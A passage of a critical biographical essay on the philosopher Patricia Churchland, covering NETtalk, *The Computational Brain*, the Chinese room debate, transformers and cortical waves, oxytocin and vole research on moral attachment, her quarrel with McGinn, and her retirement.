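Many such corrections bring the output closer to the right sound. The first training text was 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded conversation. Early on, the network used one vowel for every vowel and one consonant for every consonant, so it babbled. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after fifty it chose 95% of the sounds correctly. Without more training, it scored 78% on another 439 words from the same child, so it had not just memorised the words. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on 1,000 common words, scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words.

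In her memoir, Churchland mistakenly calls NETtalk "recurrent (loopy)" because its error signals went back to the middle layer. In a recurrent network the units' activity travels in loops, whereas in NETtalk it went only from input to output, and the error travelled backwards only to adjust the connections. Sejnowski and Rosenberg write that the method could be extended to networks with feedback connections but that they did not use any.

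She was impressed by how much such a small network had learned from examples. She recalls that she and Sejnowski suspected a colossal version could do vastly more, and says they were right. She wrote this after ChatGPT had appeared, but the 1990 article is similarly optimistic about brain-like machines. It was less clear whether NETtalk revealed anything about brains. Its makers thought it too simple to model how children learn to read, since children can already talk when they start. Churchland thought it was much harder to tell whether brains use backpropagation than whether it worked, and in the 1980s researchers knew too little about the brain's detailed circuits to find out.

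Another finding in the paper supported her view of how to study the brain. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting points and got three completely different sets of connection strengths. Yet in all three, the hidden units as a group separated vowels from consonants. Someone who examined the connections one by one would have missed this similarity.

### *The Computational Brain*

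Computational neuroscience uses mathematical and computer models to study what nervous systems compute and how. In *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988) argued that researchers could not do this only from the bottom up, by collecting details about cells. Some properties belong to whole networks, so even complete knowledge of individual cells would not explain how the brain works. They also rejected Jerry Fodor's purely top-down approach, which used models that fit the psychology and ignored the nervous system.

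Churchland and Sejnowski developed this position in *The Computational Brain* (1992), which they wrote mainly for neuroscientists. They describe the nervous system as having many levels of organisation, each of which needs its own explanations. A diagram in the article by Churchland and Churchland gives approximate sizes:

| Level | Size |
|---|---|
| Molecules | 1 nanometre |
| Synapses (the junctions between neurons) | 1 micrometre |
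| Neurons | 100 micrometres |
| Circuits | 1 millimetre |
| Maps | 1 centimetre |
| Systems | 10 centimetres |
| Central nervous system | 1 metre |

Churchland and Sejnowski doubted that the brain works like the computer programs of the day, which relied on rules, exceptions to the rules and exceptions to the exceptions. This scheme did not fit what was known about neurons or how learning changes them. They preferred models that neurobiological data could constrain, and discussed examples from vision, memory and the control of movement.

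The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman was mostly persuaded. Bridgeman (1993), in a review also called *The Computational Brain*, explains the problem the book addressed. Millions of neurons take part in any behaviour, but experimenters could usually record from only one at a time and were tempted to treat each as a detector of one thing. Twelve such detectors can signal only twelve things, whereas twelve on-off units read in combination can signal 2¹² = 4,096. He was struck by a network that had learned to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its hidden units came to respond to edges, although it had never been shown any. An experimenter who found such a cell in a brain would probably conclude, wrongly, that its function was to detect edges.

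Bridgeman also found errors, especially in the physiology. The book describes muscles as working by push and pull, but muscles can only pull. Its basic picture of the neuron was sixty years old, and it left out Karl Pribram, who had defended distributed coding for two decades when hardly any other prominent figure did. Bridgeman still judged the book a significant achievement. Crick said in an endorsement, which Powell's Books reproduces, that the book had no equivalent, but he was a friend who had tea with the authors. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences has since called the book a central and influential statement of the field's foundations.

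Churchland and Sejnowski then turned to vision with V. S. Ramachandran, whose laboratory she had been visiting. In *A Critique of Pure Vision* (1994), the three argued against the assumption that the visual system builds a detailed replica of the scene, stage by stage, without help from the other senses or from the animal's goals and movements. MacFarquhar summarises their alternative as the claim that vision evolved to help a creature survive, not to represent the world. But these functions are compatible, since an animal that represents a predator's position is more likely to survive. It is more plausible that the representation is partial, and that what an animal needs to do determines which parts it has.

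### The MacArthur Fellowship

The MacArthur Foundation made her a fellow in June 1991, while her book with Sejnowski, then titled *The Net Effect*, was awaiting publication. According to UCSD (1991), she was one of 31 winners and would receive $290,000 over five years, to spend as she liked. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Receive Prestigious MacArthur Foundation Awards* reported the same sum. A later profile gives $500,000, but that was the fellowship's amount in the 2000s.

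Churchland said her main project would be on how the brain handles time in perception, movement, memory and planning. She thought this was closely related to awareness, and told the newspaper that she could do such long projects only if she was free from teaching. None of the titles on her publication list for the following ten years is about time, though several are about consciousness. The MacArthur Foundation also credits her with influencing circuit technology and robotics, but gives no example.

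### Could a machine think?

*Scientific American* printed the Churchlands' 1990 article beside one by John Searle, who argued against "strong AI", the view that running the right program is all there is to having a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his argument one of the best-known replies to claims for artificial intelligence.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols by shape, as the rules tell him to, and hands back answers that seem to come from a native speaker. Yet he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. He sets out the argument in this form:

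1. Programs are formal: they work on symbols without regard to meaning.
2. Minds have contents, which mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but thought Searle was not entitled to assume the third step of his argument, which already contains most of the conclusion. They drew a parallel with James Clerk Maxwell's suggestion in 1864 that light is electromagnetic waves. A critic could have replied that a man who waves a magnet about in a dark room makes electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so such waves are not enough for light. But Maxwell was right, and the room stays dark because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible waves. In the same way, the Chinese room's apparent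 lack of understanding does not prove that symbol manipulation could never produce understanding.

They did expect rule-based AI to fail, but for practical reasons. Signals in a computer travelled about a million times faster than signals in a brain, yet programs took much longer than animals to recognise objects. A brain does millions of small computations at once. They concluded that a machine with a similar design might think, and that Searle's argument did not apply to it because it would not work by manipulating symbols according to rules.

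Searle answered by imagining a Chinese gym full of people who know no Chinese, each playing the part of one unit in a network. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron understands English either. They also calculated that imitating a brain this way, with one person for each neuron and a child for each connection, would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths.

But Searle had a better objection, which was that a step-by-step computer can do anything a parallel one can. NETtalk was a program written in C and run on an ordinary computer. If no program is enough for understanding, a simulated network is not enough either. The Churchlands therefore could not exempt networks from Searle's argument and had to rely on the comparison with light.

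Searle rejected that comparison too, arguing that symbols considered as symbols have no physical effects, unlike electromagnetic waves. A computer does have physical effects, such as heat and humming, but according to strong AI the hardware is irrelevant. He added that someone could read the symbols in the room as chess moves or stock market predictions, so nothing in the program makes them Chinese.

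The point about physical effects is weaker than it looks, because a running program is a physical process, and a defender of strong AI can hold that its pattern of causes matters but its material does not. The chess example is harder to answer. The obvious reply is that a system's symbols get their meaning from its connections to the world, such as through cameras and limbs. Searle rejected this reply too, but did not repeat his reasons in the article. The Churchlands admitted that nobody knew how brains handle meaning, and thought a theory of it would have to explain how coyotes take a mound of fresh dirt as a sign of a gopher.

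The two sides agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Both held that a machine could in principle think, and that holding a convincing conversation would not prove that it did. Searle also accused strong AI of being a disguised form of dualism, a charge Patricia Churchland had made against functionalism.

In 1990 no machine could hold the conversation in Searle's Chinese room, and Searle described the results from neural networks as still modest. Chatbots, which are neural networks trained on examples, can now hold that conversation in fluent Chinese. The Churchlands therefore backed the right technology, but its success has not settled whether anything in the machine understands.

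### Animals and language models

By 2024 Churchland was comparing brains with networks that had more than a hundred billion adjustable parameters. In her memoir she calls their pattern recognition remarkable but thinks they learn in a much simpler way than nervous systems do. She points out that AI systems have no motivations or emotions, no daily rhythms and no need to find food or mates or look after offspring. In her view nervous systems evolved to control movement, and intelligence is useful to an animal only if it leads to better movement, now or later. Scientists still find it very hard to understand how a dog learns to catch a ball. She leaves open whether these machines' intelligence differs from a rat's in kind or only in degree, a question she says is a favourite subject in Sejnowski's laboratory.

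Her list shows that language models are unlike animals, but not that the differences matter for intelligence. She and Paul made the same point against Searle in 1990, when they wrote that an artificial flying machine does not have to lay eggs. The argument from movement is better because it is about a task that animals do well and gives a reason why the task is difficult. Progress in robotics could overturn that argument.

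The same year, she published *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski, 2024), a paper on what language models might reveal about brains. It starts from the sentence "The cat crossed the street because it was hot", in which a reader needs context to know what "it" refers to. Older networks processed words one at a time and had trouble connecting words that were far apart. A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, processes the whole sequence together and computes how strongly each word relates to every other, a step called self-attention. For instance, it links "popcorn" more strongly to "movie" than to "ribosome".

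Words and glances arrive one after another, so the brain needs some way to keep the recent past available. The authors suggest that waves of activity in the cortex do this. When a monkey sees a small spot of light, a wave spreads across its visual cortex from the point where the signal arrived, like a ripple in a pond. The wave's centre indicates where the spot appeared, and its radius indicates how long ago. At an illustrative speed of 0.2 millimetres per millisecond, a radius of 4 millimetres means that the spot appeared 20 milliseconds ago. Several spots make overlapping waves, and the pattern depends on the order in which the spots appeared.

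Neuroscientists usually describe the activity of a population of neurons as *P(x, t) = F(x)G(t)*, where *x* is a position in the cortex, *t* is time, *F* is a fixed pattern in space, and *G* is the strength of that pattern over time. A wave moving at speed *v* has the form *P(x − vt)*, which generally cannot be split into separate factors for space and time, so the position of the activity carries information about when it began.

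There is good evidence that the waves exist. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a patch of cortex fire as a wave passes, so it need not drown out new signals. There is also some evidence that waves are useful for computing. A model network with connections like those in the visual cortex could predict its next input, but it could not after researchers shuffled the connections, even with retraining. It is still a hypothesis that brains use waves the way transformers use their stored sequences. Muller and colleagues suggest that the brain's counterpart to self-attention is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help it learn sequences of actions, but this has not been established.

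The timescales also differ greatly. A wave crosses much of the visual map in tens of milliseconds, while GPT-4, a leading model when Churchland and her coauthors wrote, could take in about 240 pages at once. They speculate that spontaneous waves might keep refreshing recent input, and that waves at the front of the brain might connect the words of an hour-long lecture. They also propose tests. If they are right, researchers who record from enough neurons should be able to use an animal's current cortical activity to reconstruct what it saw a moment earlier.

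## Later books, the work on morality and retirement

*Brain-Wise* (2002) is a textbook that applies neuroscience to the traditional topics of a philosophy course: the self, consciousness, free will, knowledge and religion. It has no chapter on ethics, which became Churchland's main subject a few years later.

Churchland says in her memoir that she deliberately avoided ethics until a talk in 2007 changed her mind. As a student she had read Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether acts are right because the gods command them, or whether the gods command them because they are right. The first answer makes morality arbitrary, and the second makes the gods irrelevant to it. Philosophers who relied on reason instead did not impress her either. Kant held that moral rules have no exceptions, which would require a doorman to tell the truth to armed Nazis looking for hidden Jews. Utilitarians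 held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but their critics also had plenty of counterexamples. Churchland writes that she found the quarrel sterile and vowed to stay out of it. But her *Published Articles, Books, Reviews, Interviews* includes papers on morality and the brain from 2002, 2003 and 2005, so she was already working on the subject when the 2007 talk gave her a hypothesis.

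### Two kinds of vole

Churchland went to hear Larry Young, a neuroscientist from Emory University, speak at the Salk Institute because she had a couple of hours free before teaching logic. Young described two species of vole. Montane voles separate after mating, while prairie voles form lifelong pairs, and the male guards the nest and helps look after the young.

Young's laboratory had compared the animals' receptors, the molecules through which a neuron responds to a chemical signal. All mammals have oxytocin and vasopressin, two signalling molecules in the brain that are involved in social attachment. But prairie voles have far more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens than montane voles, and far more vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum. Both regions are involved in reward. Montane voles' oxytocin receptors are concentrated in areas that control innate sexual behaviour,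 according to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, a 2026 review.

To test whether the receptors matter, researchers blocked them and timed how long a vole huddled with its partner and with a stranger when it could choose between them. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, another 2026 review, summarises the results. Females that received oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a partner, but not if they also received an oxytocin blocker. Blocking one type of vasopressin receptor in males before mating could prevent both the preference for the partner and the usual aggression towards strangers.

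Churchland then read everything she could find about oxytocin. She already had a reason to think about social behaviour in evolutionary terms, because since 1998 she had belonged to a San Diego group on human origins, the Center for Academic Research and Training in Anthropogeny (CARTA). At one of its meetings the primatologist Christophe Boesch described five cases in which a wild male chimpanzee had adopted an orphan and raised it to maturity. Genetic tests on urine showed that none of the males was the father. Churchland concluded that altruism requires neither religion nor language.

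### From warm blood to moral norms

In *Braintrust* (2011) she argued that attachment is the basis on which people learn morality. Her memoir gives a short version of the argument:

1. Warm-blooded animals appeared about 200 million years ago. They could forage at night, when their cold-blooded competitors had to slow down, and could live in colder places.
2. Warm blood is expensive. Gram for gram, a warm-blooded animal needs about ten times as many calories as a cold-blooded one. This favoured animals that learned quickly and behaved flexibly, and in mammals the cortex made that possible.
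3. Brains learn by growing new branches and connections, so the cortex needs room to grow after birth. Mammals therefore have immature young.
4. Immature young die without care. A turtle can lay her eggs in the sand and leave, but early mammalian mothers who wandered off had fewer surviving offspring than those who stayed. Oxytocin and vasopressin, which evolved from an older molecule, came to bind mothers and young to each other.
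5. Small genetic changes, perhaps only in where the receptors lie, extended this attachment to mates, kin or friends. How far it extended depended on how each species made its living.
6. Young animals that depend on others learn how to get along with them. In humans this learning includes the norms of the group, which vary with local conditions.

The first four steps are plausible but hard to test, because the early mammals are extinct. Churchland concedes that nobody knows exactly how the cortex evolved or became integrated with older parts of the brain. For the fifth step she cites chimpanzees and bonobos, which were one species until the Congo River separated them about two million years ago. Bonobos have more food and fewer competitors on their side of the river. Females dominate bonobo groups, and bonobos sometimes cooperate with unrelated members of other groups, which chimpanzees typically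 do not tolerate.

The gap between the fifth step and the sixth is wide. Attachment is partial, since a mother cares more about her own child than a stranger's, but many moral norms exist to restrain partiality. A judge, for instance, must not favour her brother. Churchland can say that people developed such norms when they began to live in larger groups, and she does think that farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, transformed moral life. But then history and institutions explain what the norms require, and attachment explains only why people care enough about one another to have any. Churchland calls attachment a "platform" for morality, which is compatible with this more modest reading.

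### Voles without oxytocin receptors

The early experiments relied mostly on drugs, and a drug aimed at one receptor may also affect others. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used CRISPR gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors. They made three lines of mutants and housed each animal with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week. The mutants huddled with their partners as much as normal voles did. They also attacked strangers more than their partners, although the difference was not significant in the males of one line.

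The mutants spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did. But the mutant mothers raised fewer pups, and these weighed less at weaning, probably because the mothers released less milk. According to the UCSF press release *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding* (2023), half the mutant females nursed and weaned their pups successfully. Devanand Manoli, a senior author of the study, suggested that although oxytocin had been considered a love potion, other factors might be enough without it.

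In *But What Behavior?* (2026), the neuroscientist Robert Froemke argues that the study did not show voles can bond socially without the receptors. A huddling test measures one or two aspects of a complicated relationship. He puts more weight on litter survival, which was about 50% for mutant mothers and nearly 100% for normal ones.

Later experiments partly support him. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested the animals after less time together. Normal females prefer their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Mutants showed no preference at those times, but females did after one day and males after seven. Even after bonding, mutant females were friendlier to unfamiliar males than normal females were.

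Friendship depends on the receptors more than mating does. Robert Sanders, a science writer at UC Berkeley, reported on a 2025 study of same-sex pairs of voles, led by the biologist Annaliese Beery. Normal voles preferred a companion to a stranger after one day, while mutants took up to a week. When the researchers put familiar pairs into a group with other voles, normal voles stayed near their companion at first, but mutants mixed with the group as if they had no companion there. Mutant females pressed a lever more often for a mate than for a stranger, but no more often for a friend than for a stranger.

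In the most recent study, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) found a difference between the sexes. They recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as pairs formed. After five days, all ten normal males preferred their partner, but only five of the nine mutant males clearly did, and three strongly preferred a stranger. Mutant females preferred their partner after six hours, which contradicts Sharma and colleagues' result from the same laboratory. With about ten animals in a group, either result could be due to chance. Long and colleagues conclude that oxytocin is not necessary for pair bonds but may help them form faster.

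The mutants may also have compensated for the missing receptors. In The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, Zoe Donaldson, a vole researcher who did not take part in the friendship study, said that nobody knows how much a brain adjusts when it has lacked a gene from the start. Oxytocin might also act through the vasopressin receptors, since the two molecules differ in only two of their nine amino acids. Removing the oxytocin receptors from adult voles would be a better test.

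These results weaken the fifth step of Churchland's argument. If prairie voles can form pairs with no oxytocin receptors, the density of those receptors cannot fully explain the difference between prairie and montane voles. The results do not refute her account as a whole, which never depended on a single molecule. She names vasopressin as well as oxytocin, and in her memoir adds the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. Her argument also starts from maternal care, and the mutant mothers still cared for their pups. Churchland does not mention the 2023 study in her memoir, published a year later, where she writes that small changes to the two kinds of receptor "may be all it takes" to alter a species' social style.

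She has been more careful about oxytocin in humans. In 2013 she published a paper with Michael McCullough and A. J. Mendez on the problems of measuring oxytocin outside the brain, subtitled "Can the Data on Oxytocin and Human Behavior Be Trusted?" Prospect reports that in *Conscience* (2019) she attacks the "self-promoters" on the "oxytocin bandwagon", who had recommended the hormone for social awkwardness, obesity and the inaction of Congress. UCSF notes that trials of oxytocin for autism and schizophrenia have since had mixed results.

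### Deciding without a master rule

*Conscience* also covers how people differ and how they make moral decisions. Churchland thinks the brain makes these decisions by solving a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding an option that fits many demands reasonably well when none fits them all. She denies that people consult one basic rule, such as maximising happiness or treating others as they would like to be treated.

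Suppose a nurse has promised to take her son to a football match, and a sick colleague asks her to cover a shift. Her promise, the patients, her tiredness, her reputation and her habit of saying yes all affect the decision. In a neural network, each consideration would strengthen some options and weaken others until the activity settled into a stable pattern, the decision. The rule that people should keep promises is only one of these considerations. Churchland adds that they usually can't be measured on a common scale, and that how the brain's networks settle is still largely unknown.

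Churchland's view that moral decisions involve balancing several demands explains why critics so easily find counterexamples to any single rule. But it applies just as well to a burglar choosing a house, who also has to balance several demands. Churchland says that practical reasoning means finding a *good* solution, but her theory includes no account of what makes a solution morally good.

The general philosophical version of this complaint, usually traced to David Hume, is that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. Churchland, who counts Hume among her predecessors, largely agrees. According to Prospect, she holds in *Conscience* that science cannot tell people what is right or wrong, but can "help us to understand why we care and how conscience emerged". She also denies that scientists have special moral authority. They may know relevant facts,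 but a scientist can be a "moral cretin" like anyone else. She advises people to distrust any single authority, consult widely and accept that some disagreements will remain.

The reply answers critics who think she derives morality from brain scans. It does not tell people how to judge the impulses they have inherited, and here Socrates' question is a problem for her too. If caring for others is right because humans evolved to value it, then hostility to outsiders, which may also have evolved, has an equal claim to be right. The vole experiments give this objection some empirical support, because they suggest that oxytocin helps animals reject strangers as well as bond with companions. But if caring is right for some other reason, its evolution does not explain why it is right. Churchland could answer that there is no standard beyond what people care about and can agree on after reflection.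 Many philosophers hold that view, but research on voles cannot supply the philosophical defence it needs.

In September 2020 Ben Dickson interviewed her for the website TechTalks under the title "Will Artificial Intelligence Have a Conscience?", one of several interviews that followed the book. Her theory suggests that present AI systems do not have a conscience. She holds that children acquire one because they are attached to other people and care what those people think, and she describes AI systems as having no motivations or emotions. Such a system might learn to state and apply moral norms, but it would not care whether it followed them. The theory leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that did care.

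### The quarrel with McGinn

*Touching a Nerve* (2013) came between the two books on morality and has a wider range. It extends the evolutionary story of *Braintrust* and also covers near-death experiences, aggression, sex, war, self-control, consciousness and sleep. Colin McGinn, who had criticised the Churchlands' work in 1999, reviewed it in The New York Review of Books in April 2014. He found it well written and informative, but called it "neuroscience cheerleading" and said that Churchland seemed "hopelessly lost" on philosophical questions.

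McGinn mainly criticized Churchland's reason for taking up neuroscience, which was that if mental processes are brain processes, nobody can understand the mind without understanding the brain. He answered that everything is made of particles, so by the same reasoning historians should become physicists. He had also asked Jerry Fodor, the functionalist she had attacked in 1978, whether he was the unnamed philosopher in the book who shouts "I hate the brain!" at a conference. Fodor said it sounded like him but he could not remember it.

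In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Churchland gave her usual reply, that knowledge of the brain is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the mind, as oxygen is for burning wood. McGinn responded that if the mind *is* the brain, then understanding the brain must be sufficient. This does not follow. Water is H₂O, but someone can know a great deal about single H₂O molecules without understanding waves, so Churchland's position is consistent. McGinn's comparison with historians still shows that "necessary" is too strong if it means every question about the mind requires neuroscience, since psychologists discovered a lot about memory without it.

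They also argued about whether science can explain consciousness. McGinn thinks human intelligence may be unable to do it. In the book, Churchland accused him of inferring from present ignorance that people will never know. He denied this and said his argument was about specific limits of the human mind, like those of a blind man who can never understand what colour is. She answered that an explanation of colour vision should not be expected to produce colour vision, any more than understanding pregnancy makes a person pregnant. McGinn said she had missed his point that the blind man would not *understand* colour vision, because he has never experienced colour.

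McGinn was right that Churchland had misread him, but his comparison with a blind man gives his argument little support. Scientists who study consciousness have the experience they are trying to understand, which the blind man does not. McGinn needs a separate reason to think that people who know both the experience and the brain could never connect them, and he did not give one in the exchange.

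McGinn also objected to her sentence about neurons that "made a decision" to turn the head, because people, not neurons, make decisions. Churchland said that language changes with science, and gave the example of "atom", which once meant something that cannot be split. McGinn replied that his complaint was about facts, not words. She called his sermonising "just so much spit in the wind", and he ended by saying that he saw nothing enlightening in the exchange.

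### Emerita

Churchland had probably retired from teaching by then, though sources differ on the date. Her memoir says her San Diego professorship ended in 2011, while Prospect gives 2013. Kiderra (2015), in *American Academy of Arts and Sciences Elects Two UC San Diego Professors*, calls her emeritus in April 2015, which is consistent with both dates. Her memoir gets several other dates wrong, but that doesn't settle this one.

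It is certainly wrong to date her election to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to 2003. The academy's entry on her gives 2015, as does Kiderra's announcement, although Kiderra also wrongly credits her with an Oxford doctorate. The academy elected her in the biological sciences, under neurosciences, and not as a philosopher. In 2022, according to her memoir, the university gave her its Revelle Medal for distinguished service.

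In retirement, she wrote revised forewords for new editions of *The Computational Brain* and *Braintrust* in 2018, and published a paper with two coauthors in 2020 on the right hemisphere's role in moral behaviour. In her memoir she says she now has more time to follow research on social behaviour and on neuroscience in the law, including courts' rules for deciding which scientific evidence to trust. A CARTA profile, online in August 2026, describes her as retired from the university but still an adjunct professor at the Salk Institute, working on morality and the social brain.
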